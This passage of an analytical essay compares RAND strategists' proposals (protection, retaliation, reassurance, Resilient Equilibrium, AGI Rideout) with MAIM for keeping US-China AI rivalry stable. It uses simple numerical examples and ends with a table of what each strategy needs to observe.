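In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman studies how leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible by leaving rivals less sure of each other. According to Vaynman, states that previously relied on informal understandings then tend to sign agreements with light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk by agreeing to intensive verification. If this pattern holds for AI, informal cooperation between Washington and Beijing might lead more readily to an exchange of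 lists than to inspections inside laboratories.

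## Strategies that depend less on observing the rival

Because inspections inside AI laboratories may be years away, some strategists have looked for ways to keep the peace that do not require a state to know how advanced its rival's research is. The main proposals come from three RAND researchers, Karl Mueller, Michael Mazarr and David Frelinger. Mueller and Mazarr had already argued, together with Iskander Rehman, that MAIM's threats would not be credible. The three researchers' proposals are meant to make attacks on AI projects rare and survivable while letting the projects continue.

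### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller asks what could dissuade a state from attacking another's AI development. This reverses the roles in MAIM, since the state with the AI project is now the deterrer and the would-be saboteur is the state it tries to deter. Mueller sorts the options into protection, retaliation and reassurance.

**Protection.** A state can intercept attacks, hide or harden the targets, or keep enough spare capacity to continue elsewhere. These measures work however advanced the rival's AI is, so the state mainly needs to know its own weak points. Mueller recommends having people play the attacker to find them. But the state has to pay for most of this protection in advance, and an attacker can choose whichever point is still exposed.

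Protection also does little to discourage attacks that cost almost nothing. Suppose a rival would gain 100 by stopping a project. An attack that costs 20 is worthwhile if it has a 50% chance of success, but not if protection cuts that chance to 10%. A hacking attempt that costs 1 is worthwhile even with a 2% chance of success.

Mueller calls this approach "protect and preempt", because a state might also destroy its rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. That would require far more intelligence about the rival, and he warns that it could start a major war.

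Threatening to retaliate against an attacker can be cheaper, since the United States and China already maintain large armed forces for other reasons. The victim must identify the attacker, but can do so after the attack. The threat does not deter sabotage that the victim cannot trace or that is too minor to justify a dangerous response.

**Reassurance.** A government deciding whether to attack compares the likely result with what will happen if it does nothing. Mueller cites Japan's leaders in 1941, who started a disastrous war because they thought their position was already desperate. Suppose China expects to lose 30 if it attacks American AI projects and 50 if the United States reaches AGI first. Attacking is then the lesser evil. If Washington shared enough of the benefits to reduce the second loss to 20, China would do better to wait.

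Mueller's examples of reassurance include joint development by American and Chinese companies, technology exchanges, and greater openness. He thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. The state offering them must understand what its rival fears, and the rival must be able to see that the rewards are real. A reputation for hostility could defeat the effort, because foreign governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

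Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. He thinks the actual pace matters less than leaders' beliefs about it, so he advises the US government not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. He admits that companies trying to attract investment influence these beliefs more than the government does. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. A government that believed them would have little time to build defences, and its rival would be harder to reassure.

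### Resilient Equilibrium

In February 2026 Mazarr proposed a broader strategy that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He writes mainly for the United States, and his strategy has four elements:

1. **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They also work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.
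2. **Intelligence.** The United States learns as much as it can about foreign AI programmes, watches for accidents and misuse, and improves its ability to trace attacks.
3. **Investment.** It keeps developing and using AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
4. **Resilience.** It hides, disperses, hardens and defends its AI infrastructure, and prepares the rest of society to cope with disruption.

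Mazarr considers resilience the most important of the four. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For Mazarr, it includes stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery plans, and practice at running essential services when some of their systems have failed.

He also wants states to keep the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, an ability he thinks preserved the nuclear peace. They would use many different means, so that no government could expect to get away with an attack that relied on superintelligence.

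Mazarr still wants a lot of information about the rival, but a mistake would usually do less harm than under MAIM. A warning that is only 32% likely to be right may justify repairing the software in hospitals and power stations, which needs repairing anyway, but it is a poor reason to attack a nuclear power.

The promise not to attack is harder to rely on, because a government could secretly sabotage a training run and let the victim blame a faulty chip. Shared dangers might still give both sides a reason to cooperate. In RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root extends his model of the race to include risks such as misuse and misalignment, which could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Resilience should also help, because a government has less reason to break its promise if sabotage would achieve little.

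The strategy depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly. Gradual progress would give a state time to notice it was falling behind in some field and catch up, but a sudden leap could defeat the strategy.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026, calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produce them. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster during the race to AGI and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

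The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a force that could "ride out" an attack did not have to respond immediately. Mueller said in a September RAND podcast that both superpowers feared a disarming surprise attack in the 1950s. By the late 1960s their arsenals could survive one, so leaders had more choices in a crisis. Frelinger said the system became more forgiving of errors and misunderstandings.

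The earlier example of two nervous governments shows how this might work for AI. A government that would lose 20 by striking first and 50 by being struck first preferred to strike once it thought an attack was more than 40% likely. If resilience cut the loss from being struck first to 25, the threshold would rise to 80%. The two governments in that example came to think an attack was 55% likely, which would no longer be enough to make them strike.

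Frelinger and Mueller think governments have limited influence over how fast AI advances and cannot see far ahead, so their strategy is meant to work even if a state does not know when a rival will reach AGI. But the state would still need to know which weapons it must counter. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post, says that the full proposal includes a national intelligence centre for AI and an agency to develop countermeasures quickly. It objects that Frelinger and Mueller doubt whether anyone could detect the approach of AGI, yet expect the new centre to spot dangerous applications in time.

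The two tasks do differ for some weapons. Factories have to build a fleet of AI-guided drones and soldiers have to train with it, so a rival has several chances to notice. A cyberweapon may pass through no visible stage before someone uses it. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects better targeting to favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground. He also thinks a state could gain a large advantage, at least for a while, if it alone could find every intrusion in its own networks and disable its enemy's communications.

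Frelinger and Mueller's strategy therefore depends on having time to respond. They expect the transition to be uneven and perhaps much longer than many people imagine. The strategy would fail if a weapon arrived before the countermeasure, even if American data centres were still running.

### Where these strategies conflict with MAIM

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree not to fortify AI data centres, but Mazarr wants the United States to harden, hide and disperse them. If Mazarr's plan worked, it would weaken the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends.

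In the earlier model of a state deciding whether to race, sabotage had an 80% chance of stopping the project, and a well-informed rival deterred the state. Suppose the state now spreads the work over four sites, any one of which could finish it. If an attack on each site has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of stopping all four is 41%. The expected prize from racing rises from 28 to 63, which exceeds the extra cost of racing, whether that is 44 or, if dispersal doubles the cost of the project, 54. The state therefore races, even though the rival is as well informed as before.

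In practice the rival would probably know less too. Smaller sites are harder to spot in satellite images, and a government could not give an honest list of its data centres while keeping some hidden. Governments that followed all of Mazarr's advice would have to give up the rule against concealment, even though that rule could be an early step towards verified limits.

Fortification may also look threatening. Mueller thinks most measures that protect AI projects give a state little extra power to attack anyone. This is true of walls and backup generators, but a rival may fear the research they protect. From outside, a government that protects a laboratory against sabotage looks much like one that wants to finish a superintelligence undisturbed. A rival that expects the protection to work may attack before it is in place.

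Some kinds of resilience avoid this problem. Backing up hospital records and securing the power grid protect the public without shielding an intelligence recursion. Better attribution of sabotage would help a victim without hiding anything from its rival. The choice is harder for the few sites that could train or run the most advanced models. Mueller notes that the United States would find it difficult to leave even these sites vulnerable on purpose, because its AI industry is large, has spare capacity, and belongs mostly to private companies. Those companies may also resist spending money on protection, so the government might struggle to secure the sites too.

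### What resilience cannot prevent

All these strategies allow a rival to continue a dangerous project. The rival could still gain a decisive lead or lose control of its system.

Mazarr says a decisive lead is unlikely, and that continued investment would make it less likely still. Fearon's view that nuclear weapons would still protect a country from a far more advanced rival gives this some support. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that the first country to develop advanced AI may not benefit most from it, because accidents and misuse will reduce the gains, and a country that handles them better could overtake one that started earlier.

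For example, suppose one country gains 10 units a year from advanced AI but loses 6 to accidents. Another starts three years later, gains the same amount and loses only 2. The second country catches up six years after the first one started, and is ahead from then on. This assumes that the early leader doesn't use those six years to cripple its competitor, so Jackson's argument is a good answer to fears of economic decline but does little to address fears of a disarming attack.

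The strategists say less about loss of control, and none of them explains how to deal with a rival's uncontrollable superintelligence. Mazarr includes work on alignment and control in his plans for resilience, and his other preparations would help a country recover from a limited accident. These preparations would not make a Chinese laboratory more careful, and he does not explain how a society could withstand a hostile superintelligence. Mueller's chapter sets aside the possibility that AI could take control of weapons and start wars, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Frelinger and Mueller concentrate on conflict between states, though Mueller acknowledges that people have other concerns about AI.

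Fear of catastrophe may restrain the rival somewhat. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a model of two states that have agreed to limit their pursuit of AGI. A state that expects to suffer from a disaster it might cause has a reason not to cheat. That fear does not restrain a state that thinks its system is safe and wants to get ahead, so the other state still needs a way to detect cheating.

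Detection also becomes less useful as AGI approaches. Suppose cheating would gain a state 30 units of benefit, and its rival would discover it at once and impose sanctions that took away 10 units a year until AGI arrived. The state would comply with five years left, when it would lose 50 units, but cheat with two years left, when it would lose only 20. RAND recommends that governments start early and agree on penalties that would continue after AGI arrives. The model also implies that a government must be able to monitor its own AI companies before it can prove to others that they are complying.

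MAIM is at least meant to prevent a loss of control abroad. It would succeed only if the deterring government recognised the danger in time and could do more than delay the project. A government that doubts either condition would gain more from resilience, though it would still be exposed to the danger.

### What each strategy has to observe

The strategies differ in who needs the information as well as in how much they need:

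| Strategy | What someone must observe | Who must observe it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Whether a project is becoming dangerous or its owner is holding back | The deterrer, and the target must believe that it can | Before the project succeeds, perhaps within weeks |
| Protection | Weak points in the state's own projects | The state that owns or hosts them | Before an attack |
| Retaliation | Who carried out an attack | The victim | After the attack, possibly months later |
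| Reassurance | Whether promises and rewards are genuine | The possible attacker | Before it decides to attack, and regularly afterwards |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Broad trends in foreign AI, accidents and broken promises | Both governments | Early enough to catch up, which could mean years if progress is gradual |
| AGI Rideout | New military uses of AI | The state that must counter them | Early enough to build a countermeasure |
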